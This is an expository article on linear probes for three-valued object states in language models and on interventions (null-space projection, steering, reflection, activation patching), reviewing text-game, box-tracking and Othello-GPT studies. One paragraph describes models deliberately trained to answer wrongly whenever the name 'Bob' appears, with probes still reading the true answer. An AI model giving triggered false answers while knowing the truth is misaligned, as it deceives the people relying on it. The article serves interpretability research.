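# Linear probes for three-valued object states and interventions that change a language model's answers

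## Three-way probes and interventions with them

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes a great many intermediate values. Researchers examine these values to find out what the model has inferred about the situation in a story, a board game or a list of instructions. The simplest tool for this is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train separately from the model. It takes some of the intermediate values as input and returns a label, for instance whether a key is in a drawer.

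A reader of a short story may learn that the key is in the drawer, learn that a character has taken it out, or never find out where it is. A probe for facts of this kind needs three classes, and the third raises difficulties that a two-way probe avoids. With any probe, if it reliably picks the right label, the information must be present in the model in some form, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the model's activations partway through a run and checking whether its answer changes.

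### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. It then revises these vectors in a series of steps, the layers. The running vector at one token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

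h_new = h_old + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Attention carries information from one token position to another, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Both only add to the residual stream, so the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. A signal from layer 3 can therefore still be present at layer 20, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

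An activation here is the vector at one token position and one layer. Many of the early probing experiments used BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words. Its activations have 768 coordinates.

A probe's results can depend heavily on which token's activation it reads. In a model that writes text from left to right, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the sentence "Anna took the key out of the drawer," the activation at "key" can reflect only "Anna took the key," while the activation at "drawer" can reflect the whole removal. Probes at these two words can therefore give quite different results, and neither result shows what the model has computed elsewhere.

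### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect many short texts with known labels. They run the model on each text, record the activation at the chosen position and layer, and fit the probe to predict the label from that activation. The model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on texts not used to fit it, and usually repeat the procedure at each layer to find where in the network the label becomes readable.

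Fitting means adjusting the probe's weights so that it gives the correct label a high probability. This can go wrong when some classes are much more common than others. If the key's location is unknown in nine texts out of ten, a probe that always returns "unknown" is right 90% of the time. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a study of objects that move between boxes, so they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency.

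The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a more powerful classifier might work out the key's location from traces of the words, and its accuracy would then reveal little about the model. Linear probes can go wrong in this way too, so careful studies add control tests. The restriction also rests on a working hypothesis, the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues set it out, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. They find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, but many counterexamples to the claim that all of them do.

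### The probe formula

A three-way probe turns an activation h into three probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix of weights with three rows, w_in, w_out and w_unknown, one for each class. The score for a class is the dot product of its row with the activation, plus a constant from the bias vector b. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The probe's prediction is the class with the highest score.

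Only the differences between rows affect the outcome. Dividing one probability by another shows this:

p_in / p_out = exp((w_in − w_out)·h + b_in − b_out)

Adding the same vector to all three rows would shift every score by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged, so a single row has no meaning on its own. The differences between rows give a direction from "out" to "in", another from "unknown" to "in", and a third from "unknown" to "out", which follows from the other two by subtraction. The two independent directions span a plane, and the probe's probabilities depend only on the activation's projection onto that plane, even if the activation has many thousands of coordinates.

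The plane can also reduce to a line, with "in" and "out" at opposite ends of one direction and the third class between them. A probe can capture this by giving the middle class a row of zeros and a positive bias, so that it predicts that class whenever the other two scores are both below that bias. An early experiment in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used labels of this sort, classifying word vectors as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. The neutral vectors were chosen because they had almost no component along the direction from "she" to "he". In other cases the third class has its own direction. Tang and colleagues found that, in early layers of CodeLlama-13B, the rows for "exists" and "removed" pointed in nearly opposite directions, while the row for "does not exist" was closer to a right angle with both. Angles between single rows should be interpreted with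 some caution, because adding the same vector to all three rows would change the angles without changing any prediction.

A small example with three coordinates and zero bias illustrates a three-way probe. Let w_in = (1, 0, 0), w_out = (−1, 0, 0) and w_unknown = (0, 1, 0), and let the activation after a text about the key be h = (2, 1, 0). The scores are 2 for "in", −2 for "out" and 1 for "unknown". Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.01 and 0.27, so the reading is "in". The third coordinate does not affect the reading. It stands for other information the activation may carry, such as the tense of the verb or the name of the owner.

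### What the third class can mean

Researchers have used the third class for quite different things, and their results are hard to compare unless one distinguishes these uses. Four short texts about the drawer illustrate the differences.

- "Anna is looking for her key. There is a drawer in the hall." The key occurs in the text, but its location remains open. This is "unknown" in the strict sense.
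- "There is nothing in the drawer." Here the label belongs to a place, which is empty, and the matter is settled.
- "Anna opened the drawer and found a spoon." The key never comes up at all.
- "Anna took the key out of the drawer." The key is gone from the drawer, and it must have been there before.

A probe could get each of these right from a different cue. It could recognise an object that never came up by detecting whether the word "key" has occurred, and for a removed object it may pick up the verb that describes the removal. An unlocated key has no such marker, because no sentence gives its location. High accuracy on one kind of third class is thus weak evidence about the others, and a class that mixes two kinds, such as absent and removed objects, can hide a failure on the rarer one.

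The label "unknown" means that a careful reader could not locate the key from the text. It does not mean that the model is uncertain. The model may reliably compute that the location is missing and answer, with a probability close to one, that nobody can tell. Conversely, a model sometimes splits its probability between two answers when the text is perfectly clear. The probability of 0.27 in the example does not measure the model's uncertainty either. It comes from the probe, and a probe trained with other settings might return 0.1 or 0.4 for the same activation.

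### Ways to change an activation

In an intervention, the model processes the text up to some layer, the researcher changes the activation at one or more positions, and the remaining layers run as usual on the changed values. Methods differ in what replaces the original activation vector.

Null-space projection removes the part of an activation that affects the probe's scores. The null space of W is the set of vectors for which every row gives a score of zero. Ravfogel and colleagues subtract the part of the activation that lies in the span of W's rows, which leaves the closest vector in the null space. In the example, the rows span the first two coordinates, so (2, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), all three scores are zero, and each class gets a probability of one third. With a nonzero bias, the three probabilities would generally differ from one another, but they would be the same for every text.

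Projecting out a probe's rows can remove more than necessary. If training had added (0, 0, 5) to all three rows, every reading would be the same, but the rows would span all three coordinates. Projecting them out would then erase the entire activation, including the third coordinate, which no reading depends on. Projecting out only the differences between rows avoids this, because it removes only the plane that the readings depend on.

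One round of projection is seldom enough, because activations often carry the same information along several directions, and a new probe trained on the projected activations may still recover the label. Iterated null-space projection therefore trains a new probe after each round and projects again, until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on the gendered word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent, which is chance, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85 per cent. The method removes only the information that a linear classifier can use, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may still use what remains.

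A researcher can also push the activation toward another class by adding a difference of class weights, which is one form of steering:

h_new = h + α(w_out − w_in)

The number α sets the strength of the push. (Other directions are possible, such as the difference between the average activations of the two classes.) In the example, w_out − w_in is (−2, 0, 0). Adding it once gives (0, 1, 0), which scores 0 for "in", 0 for "out" and 1 for "unknown", so the reading becomes "unknown". Adding it twice gives (−2, 1, 0), and the reading becomes "out". Any strength between 0.5 and 1.5 gives "unknown", because the push leaves the "unknown" score at 1 and lowers the "in" score below that before it raises the "out" score above it. So if a model replies that the key's location is unclear after a push toward "out", the push may have been too weak.

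Reflection across the decision boundary fits the size of the change to the activation. The boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. With zero bias and d = w_in − w_out, the mirror image of h is

h_new = h − 2[(d·h) / (d·d)]d

which in the example gives (−2, 1, 0), the same result as the double push. A three-way probe has three such boundaries. Reflecting the original activation across the one between "in" and "unknown" gives (1, 2, 0) instead, and the reading changes to "unknown".

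| Change to h = (2, 1, 0) | New activation | p(in) | p(out) | p(unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Null-space projection | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Add w_out − w_in once | (0, 1, 0) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Add w_out − w_in twice, or reflect across in/out | (−2, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Reflect across in/unknown | (1, 2, 0) | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

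In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced the mirror method for features with two values. They used iterated null-space projection to find eight directions that carry the feature. For each direction, they flipped the sign of the activation's component if it was on the wrong side of the boundary and otherwise kept it. They then multiplied these components by four to make the effect easier to see, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

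The last method needs no probe. The researcher runs the model on a second text, stores an activation from that run, and writes it over the corresponding activation in a run on the first text. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe this procedure, activation patching, and a way to score it. Suppose one text leaves the key in the drawer and an altered version has Anna take it out. Let D be the logarithm of the probability of answering "in" minus the logarithm of the probability of answering "out". The score is

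(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

where D_patched comes from a run on the altered text with an activation from the original text written in. If D is 3 for the original text, −3 for the altered one and 0 after patching, the score is 0.5, and the activation has restored half of the difference. Patching has the advantage that the model itself produced the new vector, so it is less likely to be a freak. Its drawback is that the vector brings along everything else in which the two texts differ at that position, the verb included.

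### Readable signals that go unused

The table above shows changes in the probe's output, which the arithmetic guarantees. The model's answer may not change accordingly, because the later layers have their own weights and may not use the directions the probe identified.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) examined the question systematically by erasing grammatical properties from BERT's activations with iterated null-space projection and measuring how well the model still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Yet erasing that property barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Erasing coarse part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on), by contrast, cut it from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Across the six properties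 studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure harmed word prediction.

A signal may appear unused for several reasons. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, leaving only a remnant in the last layer. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property. Or the model may keep a second copy at another position or layer and use it when a researcher erases the first. In that case, the model did use the signal, and the test missed it.

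A model can also represent the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained only on prompts where the models answered truthfully still tended to recover the right answer on the "Bob" prompts, especially from the middle layers. In the box study, Tang and colleagues could read an object's removal at two places in the sentence, but erasing this information changed the model's answers at only one of those places.

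### Changed answers that come from damage

An intervention may also change a model's answer because any large alteration to an activation can disrupt the layers that follow, whether or not it affects the property in question. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions before no linear classifier could find dependency labels, which mark how words in a sentence relate to each other. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 7.1 per cent. But removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12.3 per cent, so most of the drop needs no grammatical explanation. When they gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, which suggests that the erasure had removed other information too.

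Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and got a worse result for the iterated method. In two of the three, random projections hurt word prediction more than the targeted ones did. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average activation of all the others. For dependency labels this meant 41 projections instead of 779. Word prediction fell to 79.5 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent after 41 random projections, so the damage does seem to come from the loss of the labels. LEACE, a more elaborate method that provably removes all linear information about the property, did about as well. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already reported that,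 for gender in word vectors, a single mean projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterated method and disturbs the rest of the space less.

Pushes carry the same risk. With α = 20, the activation in the example becomes (−38, 1, 0), which is probably far from anything the model produces on ordinary text, so a strange answer would not be surprising. An answer that changes as the signal's meaning predicts is evidence that the model really uses the signal. After a push from "in" to "out", the model should answer that the key is not in the drawer and still give the right answer about the spoon.

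The relative-clause study met this standard better than most. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" has to agree with "skater", not "officers", because it stands outside the clause about the officers. Ravfogel and colleagues hid the verb and pushed BERT's activation at that position toward "inside the clause". If the model uses this signal as English grammar requires, the push should make "are" more likely. Pushes in layers 5 to 8 of 12 had this effect, raising the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points from about 8 per cent. Sentences in which both nouns had the same number showed no significant change, and pushes along random directions did not reproduce the pattern. Probes had detected the clause boundary with high accuracy in every layer, including those where the push did not have this effect. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that a linear change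 may pass through the nonlinear layers above it in ways the method cannot follow, so a failed push is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the signal than a successful push is that it does.

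## Facts about objects in text games labelled true, false or unknown

If a player takes the only object out of a chest, the chest is empty, even if the word "empty" never appears. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained a linear probe to find such implied facts in the activations of two language models. They then swapped some of the activations to test whether this changed the models' continuations. The study appeared during a dispute about whether a program trained only on text could represent the situation a text describes, or only patterns of words. It is still a starting point for research on entity tracking, the task of working out the current state of objects from a text that describes changes to them.

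### Possible situations and three labels

The three labels come from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats the meaning of a sentence as how it changes what a listener knows. A situation specifies every property and relation of every object. An information state is the set of all situations that fit the text so far. A fact is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some.

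Suppose a game has a chest, an old key and an apple, and a player reads that the key is the only thing in the chest. Two situations are still possible, one in which somebody has eaten the apple and one in which nobody has. The key is in the chest in both, so "the key is in the chest" is true. The apple is not in the chest in either, so "the apple is in the chest" is false, even though the sentence the player read never mentions the apple. "Somebody has eaten the apple" is unknown because it holds in only one of the two situations.

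For containment, the labels true, false and unknown mean in, out and unknown. An object that was never in a chest and one that a player has taken out are both labelled "out", so the labels don't record an object's history.

### Alchemy and TextWorld

Alchemy, the simpler of the two datasets, consists of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing seven beakers of coloured liquid. It has 3,657 training examples and 245 test examples. Li and colleagues put a description of the starting contents before each example, always in the same form, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". This description and the instructions together determine the contents of every beaker, so every fact in Alchemy is either true or false, never unknown.

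TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player moves between rooms and handles objects, containers and surfaces. A transcript starts with a description of the room and continues with the player's commands and the game's replies. Three automatic players produced the transcripts, one playing perfectly and two mixing in random moves. The training set had 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds, and the test set had 500 from nine others. Many facts remain unknown because a player may never open a chest or try a key. For example, whether an old key matches a door is unknown until the transcript shows it.

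To decide which facts to label unknown, Li and colleagues trained a separate BART model, the labeller, to list the true and false facts from the transcript alone. They labelled a fact unknown when the labeller's confidence fell below a threshold. The TextWorld simulator keeps a full list of true facts, including those the player has not discovered. Li and colleagues did not label all the undiscovered facts unknown because the game worlds resemble one another, and a model trained on thousands of transcripts might correctly infer that the refrigerator is in the kitchen before the player goes there.

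Whether a fact is labelled "unknown" depends on what a practised reader of these games could predict. A fact that the transcript doesn't settle can still be labelled "true" if it holds in nearly every game. The "unknown" class in the data therefore differs somewhat from the one in the theory, and its boundary depends on the threshold and on how well the labeller learned the games.

### How the probe judges a fact

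The two models, BART and T5, had 139 million and 220 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. Each has an encoder, which turns the input text into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes a continuation from those vectors. The encoder's vector for each token can depend on the words after it as well as those before, unlike in a model that works strictly from left to right. The vectors for "the first beaker has 2 green" can therefore reflect a later instruction to drain that beaker. Li and colleagues first trained both models further on the game texts to write the next instruction or the next command and reply. They then froze the encoder and trained the probe on its output.

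The probe receives each fact as a sentence, such as "the chest is open". The same frozen encoder processes this sentence, and averaging its token vectors gives a vector q. A localizer selects tokens from the game text and averages their vectors into h. In Alchemy, it selects the eight tokens of the beaker's entry in the opening description. In TextWorld, it selects every mention of the object, or of both objects if the fact relates two, such as a key being in a chest.

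For TextWorld, the probe then computes three scores:

s_k = qᵀW_k h + b_k

where k stands for true, false or unknown, and each W_k is a square matrix of weights. The highest score determines the label. This looks more complicated than a three-way linear probe, but for any one fact q is fixed, so qᵀW_k is simply a row of weights w_k, and the score becomes w_k·h + b_k. A different fact has a different q and so gets different rows from the same three matrices. With 768 coordinates per vector, these matrices contain about 1.8 million weights.

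The Alchemy probe transforms h with a single matrix and compares the result with the q of each possible content of the beaker. It labels the best match true and all the others false, so it never uses the label unknown.

Phrasing the facts as sentences made the BART probe much more accurate. The share of beakers it got right fell from 75.0 to 45.7 per cent when Li and colleagues replaced the sentence vectors with a code for the beaker's position and the amount of each colour, passed through a small trained network. The information was therefore linearly readable only relative to the model's own sentence vectors. The probe may also have been partly matching words in the game text with words in the fact, which is one reason the baselines are important.

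### Accuracy and the baselines

Li and colleagues scored the probe in two ways. Entity exact match is the percentage of objects, or pairs of objects, for which the probe labels every fact correctly. State exact match is the percentage of texts for which it labels every fact about all objects and pairs correctly.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, state | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, state |
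|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5, no training on the games | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Probe on BART, no training on the games | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Probe on a model trained only on the games | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Probe on a model with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
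| Guess each object's most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Pretraining on ordinary text contributed more than training on the games. In TextWorld, the probe recovered 38.9 per cent of complete states from a pretrained T5 that had not been trained on the games, compared with 14.4 per cent from the best model without pretraining. The pretrained models had apparently learned something about objects from general text that also applied to the games.

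The entity scores are less impressive than they look, because the baselines also score high. In Alchemy, a probe on random weights got 64.9 per cent of beakers right, only about ten points less than the probe on BART. In TextWorld, guessing the most frequent state gave 81.8 per cent. State exact match separates the conditions more clearly, although a high score is harder to get on texts with many objects. If the T5 probe got each of seven beakers right 75.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all seven right in about 14 per cent of texts, close to the observed 14.3.

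Much of the BART probe's Alchemy score comes from beakers whose contents did not change. The probe was wrong on 13.3 per cent of these and on 44.6 per cent of the beakers whose contents had changed. Since 62.7 per cent of beakers ended as they began, nearly three quarters of the correct answers were about beakers whose contents only had to be copied from the opening description. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) cites a later reanalysis that also reported that trivial cases produced most of the accuracy.

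This objection doesn't explain the whole result, because the probe was right about 55.4 per cent of the changed beakers, where copying the opening description always fails. Some of those correct answers may come from a tendency to answer "empty", which made up 63.2 per cent of its mistakes and would often be correct for a drained beaker. The probe's error rate rose from 11.3 per cent after one action to 33.4 per cent after four.

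The linear probe may also understate what the encoder contains. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the same vectors, it got 53.5 per cent of Alchemy states entirely right, compared with 7.6 per cent for the linear probe. A decoder could do some of the tracking itself, but this one scored zero on vectors from a randomly initialised model.

In TextWorld, word matching explains less. A command usually changes several facts and shares words with at most one of them. For example, closing a chest makes "the chest is closed" true and "the chest is open" false. About half of all actions share no words with any fact. The probe did best on simple properties, mislabelling "open" in 0.04 per cent of cases and "locked" in 0.47 per cent. It mislabelled containment in 1.2 per cent of cases, and compass relations between rooms, such as the kitchen being east of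 the bedroom, in 11.8 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that compass relations are harder because the model has to combine a command to go east with room names that may be many lines apart.

The 1.2 per cent figure for containment is the closest the study comes to a score for in, out and unknown. It averages all three labels, and most objects in a game are plainly not in most of its containers. A probe could do well on those easy cases and badly on objects that might be in a closed chest. The paper gives precision and recall for true and false facts but not for unknown ones, so it offers little evidence that unknown facts were easy to identify with a probe.

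### Where the facts are readable

An intervention has to change the right tokens, so Li and colleagues also tested which tokens a probe could decode an object's state from. In Alchemy, the information about a beaker was concentrated in its own entry in the opening description, especially at the colour word. A probe applied to a token from another beaker's entry did barely better than guessing the most frequent final state.

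In TextWorld, each object's vectors evidently carried a good deal of information about the rest of the scene. When the probe judged facts about a chest from mentions of another object, such as the key, its state exact match fell only from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent on T5 and stayed at 50.2 per cent on BART. On T5, reading only the last mention of an object gave 58.6 per cent, which was better than averaging all its mentions, while reading only the first gave 51.5 per cent. Alchemy has an obvious place to start editing, but a researcher who wanted to change one fact in a TextWorld transcript would probably have to edit many tokens.

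### Splicing two emptied beakers

To test whether the models use the facts the probe recovered, Li and colleagues built pairs of Alchemy texts. Both texts in a pair open with the same description of the beakers, but each then adds an instruction that drains a different beaker. Suppose text A drains the first beaker and text B drains the second. The researchers ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced A's vectors for the second beaker's entry in the opening description with the corresponding vectors from B. The words at these positions are identical in the two texts, so the vectors can differ only because of the draining instruction.

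The mixed set of vectors does not correspond to any text the encoder has read. If the decoder uses the states of the beakers, it should now treat both as empty and avoid instructions that drain, pour or mix their contents. The only draining instruction among the vectors is still for the first beaker, so any information that the second is empty must come from the spliced vectors.

To check the continuations automatically, Li and colleagues used models trained on a version of Alchemy whose instructions came from templates. The table shows the percentage of generated instructions that were acceptable after each text and after both.

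| Vectors given to the decoder | Model | Consistent with the first text | Consistent with the second text | Consistent with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first text | BART | 96.2 | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| From the first text | T5 | 93.0 | 40.8 | 37.9 |
| From the second text | BART | 24.1 | 87.7 | 16.1 |
| From the second text | T5 | 37.9 | 87.2 | 29.1 |
| Spliced | BART | 86.7 | 64.8 | 57.7 |
| Spliced | T5 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |

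With the spliced vectors, the share of instructions consistent with both beakers being empty rose from 20.4 to 57.7 per cent for BART and from 37.9 to 75.4 per cent for T5. The paper doesn't report the number of instructions, so the margin of error is unclear, but increases of about 37 points in two different models are unlikely to be chance unless the samples were very small.

After the splice, more than four in ten of BART's instructions still contradicted at least one of the two texts. Consistency with the first text fell by 9.5 points even though the first beaker's vectors were unchanged, so the edit did some damage beyond its target. But the models' behaviour shifted in the direction expected from the meaning of the change, which damage alone would not easily explain.

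A more serious uncertainty is what the spliced vectors carried. Li and colleagues swapped whole vectors without using the probe's weights. Null-space projection or a push along a probe direction would have changed only the part that the probe reads. The whole vectors may also have encoded that an instruction had just mentioned the second beaker, and the decoder may tend to avoid recently mentioned beakers. A third text that drains only half of the second beaker could separate these explanations. Splicing in vectors from that text should still make the decoder avoid the beaker if recent mention matters, but not if emptiness does. The published results don't include this comparison.

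The experiment also does not test the unknown class, because Alchemy has no unknown facts. TextWorld would allow such a test. In a transcript where nobody has opened the chest, a researcher could shift the vectors for "key" and "chest" along w_true − w_unknown for the fact "the old key is in the chest". If the model uses this signal, it should become more likely to write a command that takes the key from the chest. The opposite shift, in a transcript where the player has seen the key in the chest, should make commands that look inside first more likely. Li and colleagues tried neither, so their evidence that a model uses an "unknown" signal in its activations is only correlational.

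### Later findings about the 2021 result

Tang and colleagues found in their box experiments that models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up a state step by step across tokens or layers. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that a model updates its record of the situation as each sentence arrives. The 2021 result is compatible with their finding, because BART and T5 encode the whole text at once. An up-to-date vector at a beaker's first mention shows that the encoder has combined the description with a later instruction, but not that the model kept a running record while reading.

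Behavioural tests first made the 2021 conclusion look doubtful for small models, and then somewhat more plausible. Drożdż and Heilbron recount that earlier tests with objects in numbered boxes found no reliable tracking in models trained purely on text, even at 175 billion parameters, but did find it in models trained extensively on computer code. Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the artificial format was partly responsible, so they wrote short stories in which objects move between places. A model with 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy on these stories. Across the Pythia family of models, accuracy in choosing the right location rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion. Human participants averaged 79.3 per cent on the multiple-choice version. The smaller models also did worse when a story had more objects and moves, much as the 2021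 probe did after several actions. The story tests used no probes, and the correct answer was always a definite place.

Later work has also read a situation as a set of logical facts. The 2021 probe has to be run separately for each fact, whereas *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) describes a method that first reads individual words from the activations and then binds them into facts.

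No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a probe to label a container's contents as in, out or unknown and then intervened along the probe's directions. Tang and colleagues come close with a three-way probe, but its third class marks objects that were never in the box. The nearest experiment on the answer "unknown" is in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). In its stories, two characters each fill an opaque container with a different drink. The model must say what one character believes the other's container holds, and is instructed to reply "unknown" if the character cannot know.

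Prakash and colleagues took stories in which the first character cannot see what the second does, and paired each with a version in which the first character can. They patched activations from the version where the first character can see into a run on the version where that character cannot, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer this way in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those ranges neither patch was enough alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

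They propose that the model stores a marker at the sentence about visibility and a matching copy at the later tokens, and needs both to look up what the observed character did. Replacing only one in the middle layers leaves the two mismatched, so the lookup fails. The experiment is a causal test of an "unknown" answer, which the 2021 study lacked, but it again replaced whole vectors and used no three-way probe. "Unknown" also has a narrower meaning here, describing only what the character can know, because the text names the drink in both versions. A probe for the container's actual contents should therefore give the same reading in both versions, even though the correct answers differ.

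## Board squares labelled mine, yours or empty

A board game removes two uncertainties that remained in the text-game experiments. The rules determine the state of every square after every move, so no label depends on a threshold. They also determine which moves are legal in an edited position, so researchers know exactly how the model should respond to an intervention. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello for this purpose. (Kenneth Li, the first author, is not the Li of the 2021 text-game study.) Its linear probes failed because of how the squares were labelled.

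### The game and the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and black moves first. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. Discs never leave the board, so a filled square stays filled, although its colour may change many times.

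Othello-GPT is a small transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. A game is a sequence of these tokens, and the model learns to predict the next one. Its training data includes no information about the board's layout, which squares are neighbours or who owns each disc. Li and colleagues trained one version on roughly 110,000 games from human championships and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Most later work uses the second version, as do the results below unless stated otherwise.

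The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first in 0.01 per cent of positions, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained model. To check whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with the move C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

### Probes for black, white and empty

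For each square, Li and colleagues trained a three-way probe to label it black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. The linear probes were wrong on 20.4 to 23.1 per cent of squares, depending on the layer. The best linear probe on a model with random weights did only slightly worse, at 26.7 per cent. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were much more accurate. Their error rate fell from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 1.7 per cent after the seventh, compared with 25.4 per cent at best on random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

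The linear probes apparently distinguished empty squares from occupied ones but picked up almost nothing about colour. Around 47 per cent of the labels are black or white, so a probe that separated empty from occupied squares perfectly and assigned colours at random would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time, close to the linear probes' error rate.

### Rewriting a square by gradient descent

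To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activation until the nonlinear probe reported a different colour for one square. They did this by gradient descent, repeating the step

x_new = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation, α the step size, and L the probe's loss, which is large when its reading differs from the desired board. Training normally uses such steps to adjust a probe's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the activation changes.

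They edited only the activation at the latest move, starting at layer 4 and repeating the edit at each later layer. The next layer tends to undo a single edit because it also reads the unedited activations at earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its true colour, but this no longer happened after the edit was repeated. Starting too early meant editing the board before the model had worked it out, and starting too late left too few layers to compute new moves.

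The score compares the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allows N moves, the researchers take the model's N most probable moves and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. For example, if the board allows eight moves and the model's top eight include seven of them, the score is two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the missing legal move.

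On 1,000 positions that legal play could reach, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. Since errors come in pairs under this measure, at most 6 per cent of the edited cases contained any mistake. On 1,000 positions that legal play could never reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more informative because the model can't have memorised the legal moves for a board that never occurs.

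### Why the colour labels failed

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was wary of such a powerful method. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he argues that much simpler probes and edits should be enough to read and change a model's features, and that gradient descent can easily push activations far from their normal range. He had noticed that some neurons in the MLP layers responded on every other move. One in layer 5 responded on black's turns when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns when the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held a disc belonging to the player about to move.

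The first two moves of a game show how this affects a linear probe. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which traps the disc on E5 and turns it white. In the table, "mine" marks a disc belonging to the player who moves next.

| Square | After C5, white to move | After E6, black to move |
|---|---|---|
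| D5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E5 | black, yours | white, yours |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |

Suppose the model stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours" along one direction for each square. For E5, it stores −1 in both positions, although the disc changes from black to white. For D5, the number changes from −1 to +1, although the disc stays black. A linear probe for E5 that relies on this number gives the same answer in both positions, so it gets one of them wrong if the label is a colour. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a single weight is enough for every square in the table.

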